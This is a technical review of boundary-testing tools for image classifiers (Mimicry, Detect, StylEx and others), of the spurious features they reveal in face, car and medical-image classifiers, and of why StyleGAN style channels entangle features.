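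Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with two other tools, SINVAD and DeepJanus, on five datasets, using the same type of classifier throughout. They made 100 images per dataset with each tool and allowed up to 15,000 classifier predictions per image. On every dataset, the classifier's predictions were closer to an even split between two classes for Mimicry's images than for the other tools' images, although Mimicry's lead over SINVAD on handwritten digits could be due to chance (p = 0.28). They also counted "escapes", images for which the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two. About 20 people per dataset ticked every class they could recognise in a sample of the images.

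| Dataset | Escapes, Mimicry | Escapes, SINVAD | People saw a valid class, Mimicry | People saw a valid class, SINVAD | People saw the original class, Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 1% | 96.5% | 79.0% | 46.0% |
| Clothing | 0% | 5% | 94.4% | 75.7% | 41.7% |
| House numbers | 1% | 23% | 86.5% | 67.3% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 30% | 80.3% | 58.9% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 7% | 59% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 18.8% |

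In the journal version of *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) report images up to 25 times closer to the boundary than those from the older tools, and a validity rate up to 36% higher. The 36% matches the relative gap on CIFAR-10 in the table. Each tool contributed only ten images per dataset to the human study, so the percentages depend heavily on which images were used.

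The ImageNet row shows a limit of the method. People saw a valid class in 71% of judgements, but it was the original class in only 19% and the target class in 6%. So in nearly half of all judgements, they saw a class other than the two the classifier was undecided between. Weißl and colleagues suggest that mixing the features of two high-resolution objects can produce an unfamiliar third one. Neither of the classifier's two favoured answers is clearly right for such an image.

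Mimicry was also slow. It took about 80 seconds per image on the four datasets of small pictures and nearly seven minutes on ImageNet, while SINVAD never took more than 8 seconds on average.

The mixing can affect every layer, so it can change shape, texture and colour together. A picture halfway between a car and a truck shows where the classifier becomes undecided, but not whether the wheels, the height or the paint caused this.

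### One channel compared with whole vectors

Chen and colleagues ran both tools from 50 random seeds per task. They measured how much the pixels changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much of the picture's structure was preserved, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Detect*, the version without the relevance check, is the fairer comparison for Mimicry because neither sorts features by relevance.

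| Task | Tool | Seconds | Pixel change | Structural similarity | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Detect | 1.3 | 0.084 | 0.730 | 0.035 |
| | Detect* | 1.3 | 0.088 | 0.731 | 0.060 |
| | Mimicry | 96.8 | 0.250 | 0.420 | 2.996 |
| Gender | Detect | 1.3 | 0.098 | 0.668 | 2.442 |
| | Detect* | 3.8 | 0.115 | 0.714 | 0.566 |
| | Mimicry | 96.3 | 0.247 | 0.415 | 1.867 |
| Cars | Detect* | 3.2 | 0.094 | 0.759 | 0.644 |
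| | Mimicry | 51.0 | 0.251 | 0.332 | 0.259 |
| Dogs | Detect* | 3.7 | 0.073 | 0.819 | 0.457 |
| | Mimicry | 12.3 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.422 |

Detect* was faster and changed the image less in all four tasks, by margins far too large to be due to chance. But the times are hard to reconcile with the earlier screening experiment, in which SmoothGrad took 5.8 seconds per face. Detect*'s 1.3 seconds may leave out the screening, or it may be an average per test image. Adding 5.8 seconds would still leave Detect* about 14 times faster than Mimicry on glasses, but on dogs the gap would narrow, with Detect* taking 9.5 seconds and Mimicry 12.3.

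The table shows that Detect* makes smaller image changes than Mimicry, mostly because of how the two methods are designed. Detect* looks for the smallest step that changes the prediction, while Mimicry's search does not reward staying close to the original image. However, a small edit can still affect more than one feature.

The distance to the boundary is more informative because both tools try to reduce it. On glasses, Detect* came very close to the boundary, while Mimicry's average distance was 2.996. That is too large for a distance between sets of probabilities, so the figures for faces are probably logits. If so, 2.996 corresponds to a probability of about 95%, far from the 50% at the boundary. On cars, Mimicry came significantly closer than Detect*. On dogs, Mimicry came slightly closer, but the difference could easily be chance.

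For cars, Chen and colleagues suggest that the detector is robust and reacts only to coarse changes in the picture. This is plausible, since changing one style channel may not be enough to make a car stop looking like a car. They did not test this explanation, which they could have done by letting Detect* change several channels together.

Gender is the only task on which full Detect did worse than Mimicry. According to Chen and colleagues, limiting the search to task-relevant channels works for a localised attribute such as glasses, but gender involves changes all over the face. Detect* came much closer to the boundary by using every sensitive channel, which supports their explanation. A channel that lengthens the hair, for example, might not change the perceived gender by itself and would then fail the relevance check, even if it affected the classifier's output. If so, some of the boundary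 images from Detect* may show the classifier reacting to spurious features, so its shorter distance isn't simply a better result.

We also can't tell from the averages how often each tool reached the boundary. A tool that succeeds on half the seeds and fails badly on the rest can have the same mean as one that always stops a little short. Full Detect's distances on gender had a standard deviation of 2.275, nearly as large as their mean, so it probably did well on some faces and poorly on others.

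### What sways two accurate glasses detectors

The comparison with Mimicry shows how well Detect can reach a boundary. To find out what the classifiers rely on, Chen and colleagues ran the full procedure from 88 seeds on each of the two glasses detectors.

One detector is a ResNet50, a convolutional network, and the team trained all of its layers further on CelebA. The other, SWAG ViT, is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. The team froze its pretrained layers and trained only a small two-layer classifier on top. They chose this detector because an earlier study had reported that such models resist spurious features.

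To summarise each detector, they calculated a relevance ratio:

R = influential channels that change the glasses / all influential channels

A ratio of 1 would mean that every channel above the 40% confidence threshold changed the glasses.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential inputs found | 548 | 524 |
| Influential inputs kept for the analysis | 415 | 168 |
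| Kept inputs labelled relevant | 329 | 55 |
| Kept inputs labelled spurious | 86 | 113 |
| Relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |

SWAG ViT has a lower ratio than ResNet50, despite its reputation for robustness. The ratio counts channels, some of which are counted as both relevant and spurious. Counting inputs instead would widen the gap, with ratios of 0.79 for ResNet50 and 0.33 for SWAG ViT.

Most of the gap comes from the relevant inputs, of which ResNet50 has six times as many as SWAG ViT. Their numbers of spurious inputs, 86 and 113, are much closer. The ratio can therefore mislead a developer who mainly wants to know how often a detector uses shortcuts. A detector that became more sensitive to glasses would get a higher ratio even if it reacted to eyebrows exactly as before.

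The analysis also covers much less of SWAG ViT's behaviour than of ResNet50's. Chen and colleagues kept only channels that were influential on more than one input, which left 94 of 236 channels for ResNet50 and 60 of 450 for SWAG ViT. This removed about a quarter of ResNet50's influential inputs but two thirds of SWAG ViT's. The filter is reasonable, since an effect seen only once is weak evidence of a consistent pattern. But SWAG ViT's reactions seem to be spread over hundreds of channels, and the ratio of 0.41 describes only the minority of reactions that involved a recurring channel.

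The leading spurious features for the SWAG ViT detector affected the whole picture or the outline of the face, such as face width, contour, lighting intensity and exposure. Those for the ResNet50 detector were more local, such as eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames. Chen and colleagues conclude that fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tend to overfit to local cues, while weakly supervised transformers tend to rely on global ones.

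Two detectors are not enough to support such a general conclusion. These two differ in architecture, in their original training, and in whether the team adjusted all the layers or only the last two. Any of these differences could explain the gap. So could chance, because two networks of the same design can learn different shortcuts from different random starting weights. Separating the causes would require also training a ResNet50 with frozen layers and a fully fine-tuned transformer, and repeating each several times. The result supports a narrower but still useful claim, that two detectors with nearly the same accuracy reacted to different things.

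Chen and colleagues found that the relevant channels were concentrated in the generator's layers up to 16 pixels wide, as one would expect for glasses. They place the spurious channels mainly in the middle and late layers, but later, when discussing cars, they describe the spurious channels for glasses as confined to the coarse layers. These descriptions contradict each other, so neither is a reliable guide to which layers a tester should search.

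The car detector was YOLOv8, an off-the-shelf model that finds and labels objects in photographs. Across 50 seeds, its leading spurious features included colour saturation, a bronze tint and contrast. A car stays a car when its colour changes, so these features are more likely to reveal real faults than a change of shape. The team counted every channel of the car generator as irrelevant from the start, so YOLOv8 has no relevance ratio.

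### What a heatmap misses

Chen and colleagues compared Detect's findings on glasses with those of spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), an established method for finding shortcuts without a generator. SpRAy computes a heatmap for each photograph, showing how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer, and then groups similar heatmaps into clusters. If a classifier recognised some photographs by a watermark in the corner, their heatmaps would highlight that corner and form their own cluster. A person then checks the clusters for patterns that are irrelevant to the task.

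On the glasses photographs, SpRAy's calculation suggested nine clusters, but a plot of the heatmaps showed a mostly continuous cloud. In the clusters that the team inspected, the heatmaps repeatedly highlighted the area around the glasses. A good detector should use this area, but the area also contains the eyebrows and the frames, whose style influenced ResNet50. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that place matters. *Explaining in Style* makes the related criticism that heatmaps are poor at showing features with no fixed location, such as size or colour. A photograph's exposure, one of SWAG ViT's spurious features, has no fixed location either, because it affects every pixel.

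Chen and colleagues conclude that SpRAy fails to identify these spurious patterns reliably. Their comparison shows that Detect gives a tester more specific suspicions, but not that those suspicions are correct, because nobody knows the full list of shortcuts in either detector. A fairer test would be to plant a known shortcut, as Luo and colleagues did when they trained an age classifier to rely on bangs, and see which method finds it. The result may also depend on the implementation, since Chen and colleagues found no official code for SpRAy and wrote their own version from the published description.

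### Repairing a detector with generated faces

If Detect's results are right, a developer should be able to use the generated images to correct the classifier. Chen and colleagues tried this with ResNet50. They trained it a little further on the glasses task, using a mix of 80% original CelebA photographs and 20% generated faces with labels from Detect's last step. They changed only the last layer, used a small learning rate and made at most 20 passes through the data.

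| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA photographs | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Generated faces held out from training | 0.935 | 1.000 |

The held-out faces were a random fifth of those the vision-language model had relabelled. The detector had not seen these images in training, so it reached 100% by learning something that carried over to other faces made in the same way.

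But the faces in both groups came from the same generator and from searches against the same detector, and the same vision-language model labeled them. If that model labels very faint frames "no glasses", the detector can learn to do the same and be scored as correct. It could also learn to handle a peculiarity of the generator that never occurs in photographs, such as the way it blurs half-removed frames. A random split makes this easier because it can put two versions of one face, or two faces changed through the same channel, in different groups. The test would be stricter if each starting face and each channel appeared in only one group.

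The experiment also measures only accuracy. A repaired detector might classify every held-out face correctly, yet its confidence could still drop by half when the eyebrows move. Running Detect again on the repaired detector would show whether its relevance ratio had risen, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing this. The repair changed only the last layer, so the network still computes whatever it computed about eyebrows, and only the weight given to that information can change.

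The detector's accuracy on CelebA stayed at 0.997, so the extra training on unusual images did not damage its ordinary performance, as such training can. This does not show that the detector improved, because it had only about three errors in a thousand left to correct, and CelebA's test photographs share the regularities that allowed the shortcuts in the first place. A more convincing test would use photographs that break those regularities, such as people with thick eyebrows and thin frames, or portraits taken in unusual light. It would also help to train a second copy of the detector on the same number of unedited generated faces. If that copy improved as much, the gain would not be due to Detect's choice of channels.

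### What StylEx found in medical classifiers

Anyone can judge whether glasses should matter to a classifier, but features in medical images are harder to judge because the classifier may use a sign that doctors don't know about. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight classifiers of eye photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Each dataset had more than 100,000 images.

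The researchers changed one style channel at a time, as in the original method. They moved each channel by a fixed multiple of its own standard deviation, which avoids the uneven steps that Detect's fixed shift of 10 can produce. They ranked the channels by how often the change moved the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15. A panel of engineers, social scientists and medical specialists then looked at the changed images and discussed what each channel represented and why it might affect the classifier.

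The table lists some of their findings. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| The classifier predicts | Image | AUC | Change that raised the prediction | The panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | outside of the eye | 0.873 | spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflection | known signs |
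| Low haemoglobin | outside of the eye | 0.791 | thicker eyeliner | confounder |
| High long-term blood sugar | outside of the eye | 0.702 | paler edge of the eyelid | possible new sign |
| High blood pressure | retina | 0.778 | narrower small arteries | known association |
| Smoking | retina | 0.708 | wider veins | known association |
| Male sex | retina | 0.939 | more visible vessels behind the retina | opposite of earlier studies |
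| Any abnormality | chest X-ray | 0.969 | larger left side of the heart | known sign |
| Black race | chest X-ray | 0.961 | bones that stand out more | cause unclear |

Cataracts and enlarged hearts served as a check on the method, because doctors already know the signs of both, and StylEx found those signs without being given them. *Explaining in Style* had reported a similar result for a classifier of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, where the top channels matched known signs of the disease. This agreement makes it more believable that the method can also find real influences that nobody expected.

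Eyeliner is the clearest example of a shortcut. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely than other patients to wear eyeliner. Lang and colleagues had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and the eyeliner channel raised its predictions of both low haemoglobin and "female". The panel concluded that the classifier was probably using makeup as a sign of sex and age, and that developers would have to correct this before anyone used it on patients. Less prominent blood vessels on the white of the eye, a legitimate sign from the same channel list, also raised the prediction of low haemoglobin.

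The chest X-ray classifier reacted to the image's exposure as well as to the heart. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to stand, and the quality of these X-rays varies more. Poor exposure can therefore indicate that a patient is sick without showing anything about the disease. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate classifiers for portable and standard X-rays as one remedy. However, they describe the effect inconsistently, writing in one passage that darker, overexposed images raise the prediction of "abnormal" and in two others that underexposed images do.

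Some findings seemed to reflect how the dataset was collected. A pale ring around the cornea lowered the prediction of high blood sugar, even though both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suspected that the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

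Lang and colleagues stress that these explanations are hypotheses. The experts proposed them after seeing the results, which makes it easy to find a reason for any result. For example, a higher collarbone lowered the prediction of Black race on chest X-rays. The panel's account of portable X-rays and hospital admissions implied the opposite, so the panel suggested that the unusual mix of patients in the dataset might be the reason. Changing a channel shows that something in the image affects the classifier, but explaining why requires further data.

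The experts could clearly see some changes that they couldn't describe or explain, but Lang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The results are also more informative for some classifiers than others. The researchers aimed for an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, to make sure that each classifier had learned something relevant, but four of the eight fell short, and the ones for blood sugar and smoking were close to 0.7. The method also depends on images taken in a standard way, so it works less well for images such as photographs of skin conditions, where the background, angle and lighting vary a lot.

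Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) used a version of StylEx on chest X-rays in *CheXplaining in Style*. They trained classifiers to tell healthy X-rays from those with an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a partly collapsed lung. StylEx's search method, AttFind, took 12 hours per search, so they developed a faster one, EigenFind. It finds the main directions in which the styles vary and tries only the top eight, which takes five minutes.

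| Condition | Predictions changed, AttFind | Predictions changed, EigenFind |
|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung | 94% | 94% |
| Enlarged heart | 96% | 95% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 94% | 91% |

These figures are for 600 images per condition. The faster search is almost as good at changing the prediction, but each of its directions alters many style channels at once. Atad and colleagues asked radiologists to list the signs of each disease. They then altered ten healthy X-rays along each of the three strongest directions, and the radiologists looked for those signs in the results. Most of the main signs appeared, which suggests that the classifiers had learned medically relevant features. But every direction produced at least two of the listed signs, so the test could not show which of them had influenced the classifier.

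In one example, the edit added a pacemaker to the X-ray, and the classifier's answer changed from "healthy" to "enlarged heart". Atad and colleagues describe the pacemaker as a relevant indicator of heart disease. A tester might call it a shortcut, because a pacemaker is a sign of treatment and doesn't enlarge the heart. Before reporting it as a fault, the tester would have to rule out the possibility that the edit also widened the heart slightly and the classifier reacted to that. Pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur in the same patients, so the generator may have learned to draw them together.

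## Why does changing one channel still change several features?

A single style channel can change several features partly because the generator learns from photographs in which many features occur together, as pacemakers and enlarged hearts do in chest X-rays. Other reasons have to do with how people name features and how StyleGAN builds an image. The ten attributes for which Wu and colleagues found no clean single-channel control are useful examples for telling these reasons apart.

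### The ten attributes

Wu and colleagues ranked the channels for each attribute by how consistently each one deviated from its average, and checked only the top 30 by hand. None of those channels gave clean control over the following ten attributes.

| Attribute | What Wu and colleagues report about it |
|---|---|
| High cheekbones | correlated with smiling |
| Big lips | correlated with skin colour |
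| Bags under the eyes | correlated with eye size |
| Young | needs several channels, because wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each have their own |
| Arched eyebrows | the search by image region found a channel, (9, 30) |
| Bushy eyebrows | the search by image region found a channel, (12, 325) |
| Big nose, brown hair, chubby, straight hair | correlated with other attributes, without details |

The numbers in brackets are the layer and the channel, both counted from 0. The two eyebrow attributes do have clean controls, so the problem here is the search rather than the generator, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

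The search may have missed other controls too. One of the five channels for wavy hair ranked 28th, and it would have been missed if it had ranked 31st. The ranking also works best for attributes at one end of a scale. Brown hair lies between black and blond, so a channel that controls how light the hair is would have a fairly ordinary value on brown-haired faces and would rank low. Straight hair may be a similar case, since turning down one of the wavy-hair channels might straighten the hair. The ten attributes may therefore not all be entangled, though some, such as high cheekbones, probably are.

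### Features that occur together in the photographs

The correlations in the table have different origins. High cheekbones and smiles appear together because smiling lifts the cheeks. Lip size and skin colour vary together across the people in the photographs, but neither causes the other. The channel for earrings is entangled with gender, a correlation that comes from fashion. A generator trained on portraits cannot distinguish these cases because it learns only which features appear together.

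*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* measured such correlations in 500,000 generated faces. Gender, age and eyeglasses were strongly correlated, partly because older men in the training photographs are more likely to wear glasses. Moving a face in the direction for "glasses" also changed its age and gender.

A correlation in the photographs can affect what a single channel does because training gives the generator little reason to keep the correlated features in separate channels. In principle, the generator could have one channel for smiles and another for cheekbones, and the mapping network could raise both together most of the time. To see why training doesn't particularly favor this arrangement, suppose two channels, A and B, always have equal values in the faces that the generator produces during training. The numbers below are invented.

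| How the generator uses A and B | A = 2, B = 2 (training) | A = 4, B = 2 (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Smile = A, cheekbones = B | smile 2, cheekbones 2 | smile 4, cheekbones 2 |
| Smile and cheekbones both = (A + B) / 2 | smile 2, cheekbones 2 | smile 3, cheekbones 3 |

Both generators produce the same faces in training, so the discriminator cannot distinguish them. Their outputs differ only when a tester changes A without changing B, which never happens in training.

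Real correlations are weaker than this. Some people smile without prominent cheekbones, and a generator that always changed the two features together could not produce their faces. A generator that partially mixes A and B could, for example by using 0.7A + 0.3B for the smile and 0.3A + 0.7B for the cheekbones. Suitable values of A and B then produce every combination of the two features, but changing A alone still affects both.

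A generator may therefore still be able to produce features separately even when one control changes them together. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) separated correlated attributes by projection, which roughly means removing the part of one attribute's direction that points along another's. In an earlier paper from the same group, this method added glasses while largely preserving age and gender. But the correction adjusts many numbers at once, and a tester who changes a single style channel adjusts only one, so they cannot cancel its side effects.

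### Broad features and the case of "young"

Wu and colleagues also use correlation to explain why they found no single channel for "young". They found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, which all correlate with age, and concluded that controlling age requires changing several channels.

This explanation combines two different relationships. Glasses are more common among older people, but a young person who puts them on still looks young. Wrinkles and grey hair, however, are part of what makes a face look old. If a generator changed a face's age from 25 to 75 but left the skin, hair, eyelids and every other visible detail alone, the picture would not change. "Young" is a broad feature that depends on narrower ones, an arrangement called a feature hierarchy. A better mix of training photographs could weaken the link between age and glasses, but the generator would still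 have to change wrinkles, hair or other signs of age to make a face look older.

*Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* reports a single channel for "young", which Wu and colleagues did not find. Its search averaged the gradient of an age classifier's output over faces that the classifier labelled young, and led to channel 435 of layer 3. The paper describes this channel as controlling skin wrinkles. It also acknowledges that youth shows in the hair, the eyebrows and other features, so a single channel may represent it incompletely. Both studies therefore found that one channel can smooth the skin, and they differ only in whether they label it "wrinkles" or "young".

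A classifier's output can hide this distinction, as in this invented example. Suppose an age classifier gives a face a logit of −1, where positive values mean "old". Wrinkles add 1.5, grey hair adds 1 and glasses add 0.5. Turning up the wrinkle channel raises the logit to 0.5, which changes the classification to "old", so a search based on the classifier's output lists the channel as a control for age. A person looking at the picture would see that the skin is wrinkled but the hair is still dark.

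Nothing in StyleGAN's design prevents a broad feature from having its own channel. A feature map in an early layer could carry a signal for "old", and later layers could respond to it by adding wrinkles in one place and greying the hair in another. Gender is about as broad as age, and Wu and colleagues found a channel for it, (9, 6), in one of the layers 32 pixels wide. They report that changing this channel unmistakably changed the gender, while the hairstyle stayed the same and the face changed only slightly.

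Age may be harder because its signs are spread over more of the network. The glasses channels are in the layers 8 pixels wide, while the grey hair channel, (11, 286), is in a layer 64 pixels wide. A channel that controlled both glasses and grey hair would probably have to act early, and the network would have to learn to carry its signal to the layers that produce each feature.

Even then, a perfect "young" channel would change wrinkles and grey hair at the same time. If the feature list included youth, wrinkles and grey hair, the channel would count as entangled even though it worked as intended. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the latent space cannot be perfectly disentangled because some features are hierarchical and depend on one another. In practice, a tester can avoid this problem by choosing features at one level of detail. A tester can ask for two faces that differ only in wrinkles,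 but not for two that differ in age and match on every visible sign of it.

### What later layers do with a coarse change

StyleGAN's layers form a hierarchy in which each layer passes its output to the next, so a change in an early, coarse layer reaches every later layer. At least 14 of the 17 main convolutions come after the glasses channels.

Low resolution adds to the problem. One cell of an 8 by 8 feature map corresponds to a square of 128 by 128 pixels in the finished face. An eye, the eyebrow above it and the rim of a pair of glasses can easily fall within one such square, so a channel at this level cannot mark out the rim precisely. Later layers must generate the details from this coarse signal. This fits Chen and colleagues' example, in which changing the glasses also slightly affects the nearby shading or the shape of the eyebrows.

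Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, studied how far such effects spread in the original StyleGAN, trained on a mixture of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. They generated 500,000 images and used existing classifiers to score each one for layout, room type and attributes such as indoor lighting. For each property, they found the direction in latent space that best separated the 2,000 highest-scoring images from the 2,000 lowest-scoring ones. They then moved new images along that direction in only some layers and measured how much the score rose.

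They also asked 20 people which layers were best for changing each kind of property. The network has 14 layers. The first two are the "bottom", the next four "lower", the next six "upper" and the last two "top".

| Property | Bottom | Lower | Upper | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the room | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Objects | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Attributes, such as lighting | 0% | 5% | 85% | 5% |
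| Colour scheme | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The classifier scores showed the same order. When Yang and colleagues changed the layout, the scores for scene attributes such as lighting and materials hardly moved, so not every early change upsets everything that comes later. The later layers kept their styles and apparently produced the same lighting and materials in a room of a different shape. The entanglement they found was between attributes at the same level. For instance, increasing the indoor lighting also changed the natural lighting.

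This is good evidence that a coarse change need not disturb fine features, but it has gaps. The score counts only increases:

Δs = average of max(score after − score before, 0)

An edit that made every room less sunny would therefore score zero for sunlight. The directions also change many channels at once, so the result does not directly apply to single channels. The scores can stay the same even when the picture changes. For example, if the camera moves left, a classifier may still detect wooden furniture even though its position in the image has changed.

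Coarse layers affect later ones most clearly through the position of things. Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues (2021) found in *StyleFusion* that combining the hair from one generated face with the features of another was especially difficult when the two faces differed in pose or lighting, since the appearance of hair depends on both. Their method first uses a separate latent code to give all the images a common layout, then combines the regions. A tester who changes one channel has no such alignment step. If the channel turns the head a little, the hair, ears and shadows all have to move with it.

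Room type is a second example of a broad feature with its own control. When Yang and colleagues moved an image of a living room towards "bedroom", the sofa turned into a bed and pillows, while the ceiling, the floor and often the lamp stayed. When they then moved it towards "dining room", the bed turned into a table and chairs. Because a bedroom differs from a living room in its furniture, the direction that controls room type has to change several objects at once.

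### When features and channels do not match one to one

Some apparent side effects come from the labels. Black hair and blond hair are opposite ends of one scale, but a tester who treated them as two features would mistake their shared channel, (12, 479), for an entangled one. The three channels shared by bangs and a receding hairline may be a similar case, because both labels describe how much of the forehead shows. Replacing both labels with one, such as "visible forehead", would remove the overlap.

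The opposite case, in which several channels control one feature, causes difficulties. Wu and colleagues found that each of the eight channels for bangs produces a different hairstyle. Changing one of them therefore changes the style of the bangs as well as their presence. If each of the four glasses channels contributes only part of the signal, a tester who uses just one needs a larger step to remove the glasses, and any side effects of that channel grow with the step.

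Control over one part of a face can be spread across many channels. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* used gradients to measure how strongly the mouth region responded to each of the 9,088 channels. The 200 most influential channels accounted for 40.6% of the total response, and the paper takes this as a sign that a small group is in control. But the other 8,888 channels accounted for almost 60%, each with about a thirtieth of the influence of a top-200 channel on average. That is too weak to be useful for editing mouths, but it suggests that changing almost any channel can slightly alter the mouth region.

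Changing several channels together can make an edit more complete, but not necessarily cleaner. The researchers got a usable beard edit by changing the three strongest channels of one layer. Combining the channels of the three strongest layers had a different effect, and moving along the gradient in the whole style space severely distorted the face. They describe the right balance between channels as an open problem.

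### The same step on a different face

A channel's effect also depends on the values of the other channels. *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation* derives an approximate rule for this. If a tester changes only the style of feature map i, by Δsᵢ, then output map k changes in proportion to

Δsᵢ × (Wₖᵢ ⋆ Fᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is the feature map, Wₖᵢ contains the weights from it to output map k, and ⋆ is convolution. The tester chooses Δsᵢ, and the weights are fixed after training. But the earlier layers produce Fᵢ using their own styles, which differ from face to face.

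Suppose the map has a value of 4 around the chin on one face and 0.5 on another. The same step then has eight times as much effect on the first chin. If the map on the second face is strongest at the corner of the mouth, the step mainly changes the mouth. The channel, the step and the weights are the same in both cases. (Demodulation adds a further dependence, because it rescales each weight according to all the styles in the layer.)

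In the paper's main example, changing one style channel added a goatee, but only an incomplete one, because the feature map was active in only part of the chin. To fill in the rest, the researchers had to change the map itself. They searched for styles in the previous layer that made the map strong inside the target region and weak outside it. For most attributes, they then computed the map from an equal mixture of these styles and the original ones. The finished goatee therefore depended on channels in two layers.

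The search for hair channels in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* showed the same dependence. Gradients from a face with black hair revealed the channel response to black hair but not to red hair. The paper therefore averaged over many faces, which finds more channels but can also hide that a channel has different effects on different faces.

Wu and colleagues' count of locally active channels also suggests that a channel's effect can vary between faces, since the majority that failed their test probably includes some channels that act on different regions in different faces. Nobody can check every way channels might influence one another, because the channels on feature maps alone form about 18 million pairs. But a tester can inspect a channel's effect on each face used in a test instead of relying on a few examples.

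### Can a generator learn separate features without labels?

StyleGAN is trained without labels, so its training data doesn't specify which features people consider separate. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) proves that this is a fundamental obstacle. For any latent vector z with at least two entries that vary independently, there are infinitely many functions f that mix the entries completely, so that changing any entry of z changes every entry of f(z), yet f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.

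Two independent random numbers from a normal distribution make this concrete. Let z₁ control smiles and z₂ control hair colour, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The new numbers are also independent and follow the same normal distribution. A generator that takes u₁ and u₂ as inputs can recover z₁ and z₂ and produce the same faces with the same frequencies. But changing u₁ now alters both the smile and the hair. A training method that uses only the images cannot determine which of the two generators has separate controls. Unlike the earlier example with smiles and cheekbones, this one doesn't depend on a correlation between the features.

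The theorem rules out a disentanglement method that works for every possible model and dataset. Locatello and colleagues point out that disentanglement may still be possible in practice if the model and the data have a suitable structure, so StyleGAN's channels need not be entangled. If the channels of a particular StyleGAN do separate features well, the reason must lie in its architecture, training procedure or training photographs.

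The architecture may explain why S does better than W. If every vector w were rotated and the matrices M adjusted to undo the rotation, the styles and images would stay the same. Nothing in the synthesis network therefore distinguishes one set of axes in W from another. In S, each axis belongs to one feature map, and the network shrinks negative values separately in each map. Mixing two maps before this step gives a different result from mixing them afterwards, so replacing the channels with mixtures would change the generator. This distinguishes the axes of S from other possible axes, but it does not guarantee that any of them matches a feature people would name.

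The theorem also fits Z better than S. It requires independent entries, which z has, whereas the style channels all depend on the same w. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent entries but did not prove one.

They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods designed to separate features. The random starting point and the training settings affected how well a model separated features more than the choice of method did. Without labels, they found no reliable way to tell which models had separated them well. The models were variational autoencoders with ten latent numbers, trained on simple shapes and objects, so the result may not apply to StyleGAN. If it does, two face generators trained on the same portraits could separate features to different degrees, and a tester would have to check each one.

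### What correlated training data does to a model

The datasets in that study contained every combination of features equally often, unlike datasets of photographs of people. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when two features are correlated. Its introductory example is foot length and body height. People can imagine a tall person with small feet, but a model trained on photographs may learn a single factor for size.

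Träuble and colleagues proved that separate controls can be a disadvantage when features are correlated. If the entries of the latent vector vary independently and each controls one feature, the model produces all combinations of the features, including those missing from the data, so its images have the wrong distribution. Under the conditions of the proof, a model can match the data perfectly only if its latent vector is entangled. Locatello and colleagues had shown that training cannot identify the separated solution. The later proof shows that, with correlated features, training can actively favour an entangled one.

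For StyleGAN, the proof again applies most naturally to Z, whose entries are independent. It also assumes a smooth one-to-one match between features and latent entries, which a real face generator is unlikely to satisfy exactly. The entries of W and S do not have to be independent. The mapping network can produce correlated styles, so each style channel could control one feature while the generated faces still showed the right correlations. Karras and colleagues expected training to make the factors more separate in W, because realistic images should be easier to generate from separate factors. The proof therefore does not explain the entangled channels in S, though it shows that the correlations must arise somewhere between z and the image.

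To measure this effect, Träuble and colleagues trained thousands of variational autoencoders on artificial images in which they had correlated one pair of features. The table shows an entanglement score for that pair, with the typical score for the other pairs in brackets. Higher scores mean the two features are harder to separate.

| Images and correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None |
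|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D scenes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| Flat shapes: orientation and position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| Robot arm: two directions of movement | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

Entanglement increased with the correlation in all three cases, but the increase was large only for the 3D scenes, so other properties of the images clearly matter too. The table supports the idea that correlation causes entanglement. It doesn't show how much entanglement to expect in a face generator, because Träuble and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to high-resolution images.

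One model trained on the strongly correlated 3D scenes could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. It had spread the two features over two latent numbers, and suitable pairs of values produced those combinations. Similarly, in InterFaceGAN, the generator could add glasses without ageing the person once the researchers had corrected the direction. Both models could draw the features separately, but no single control separated them.

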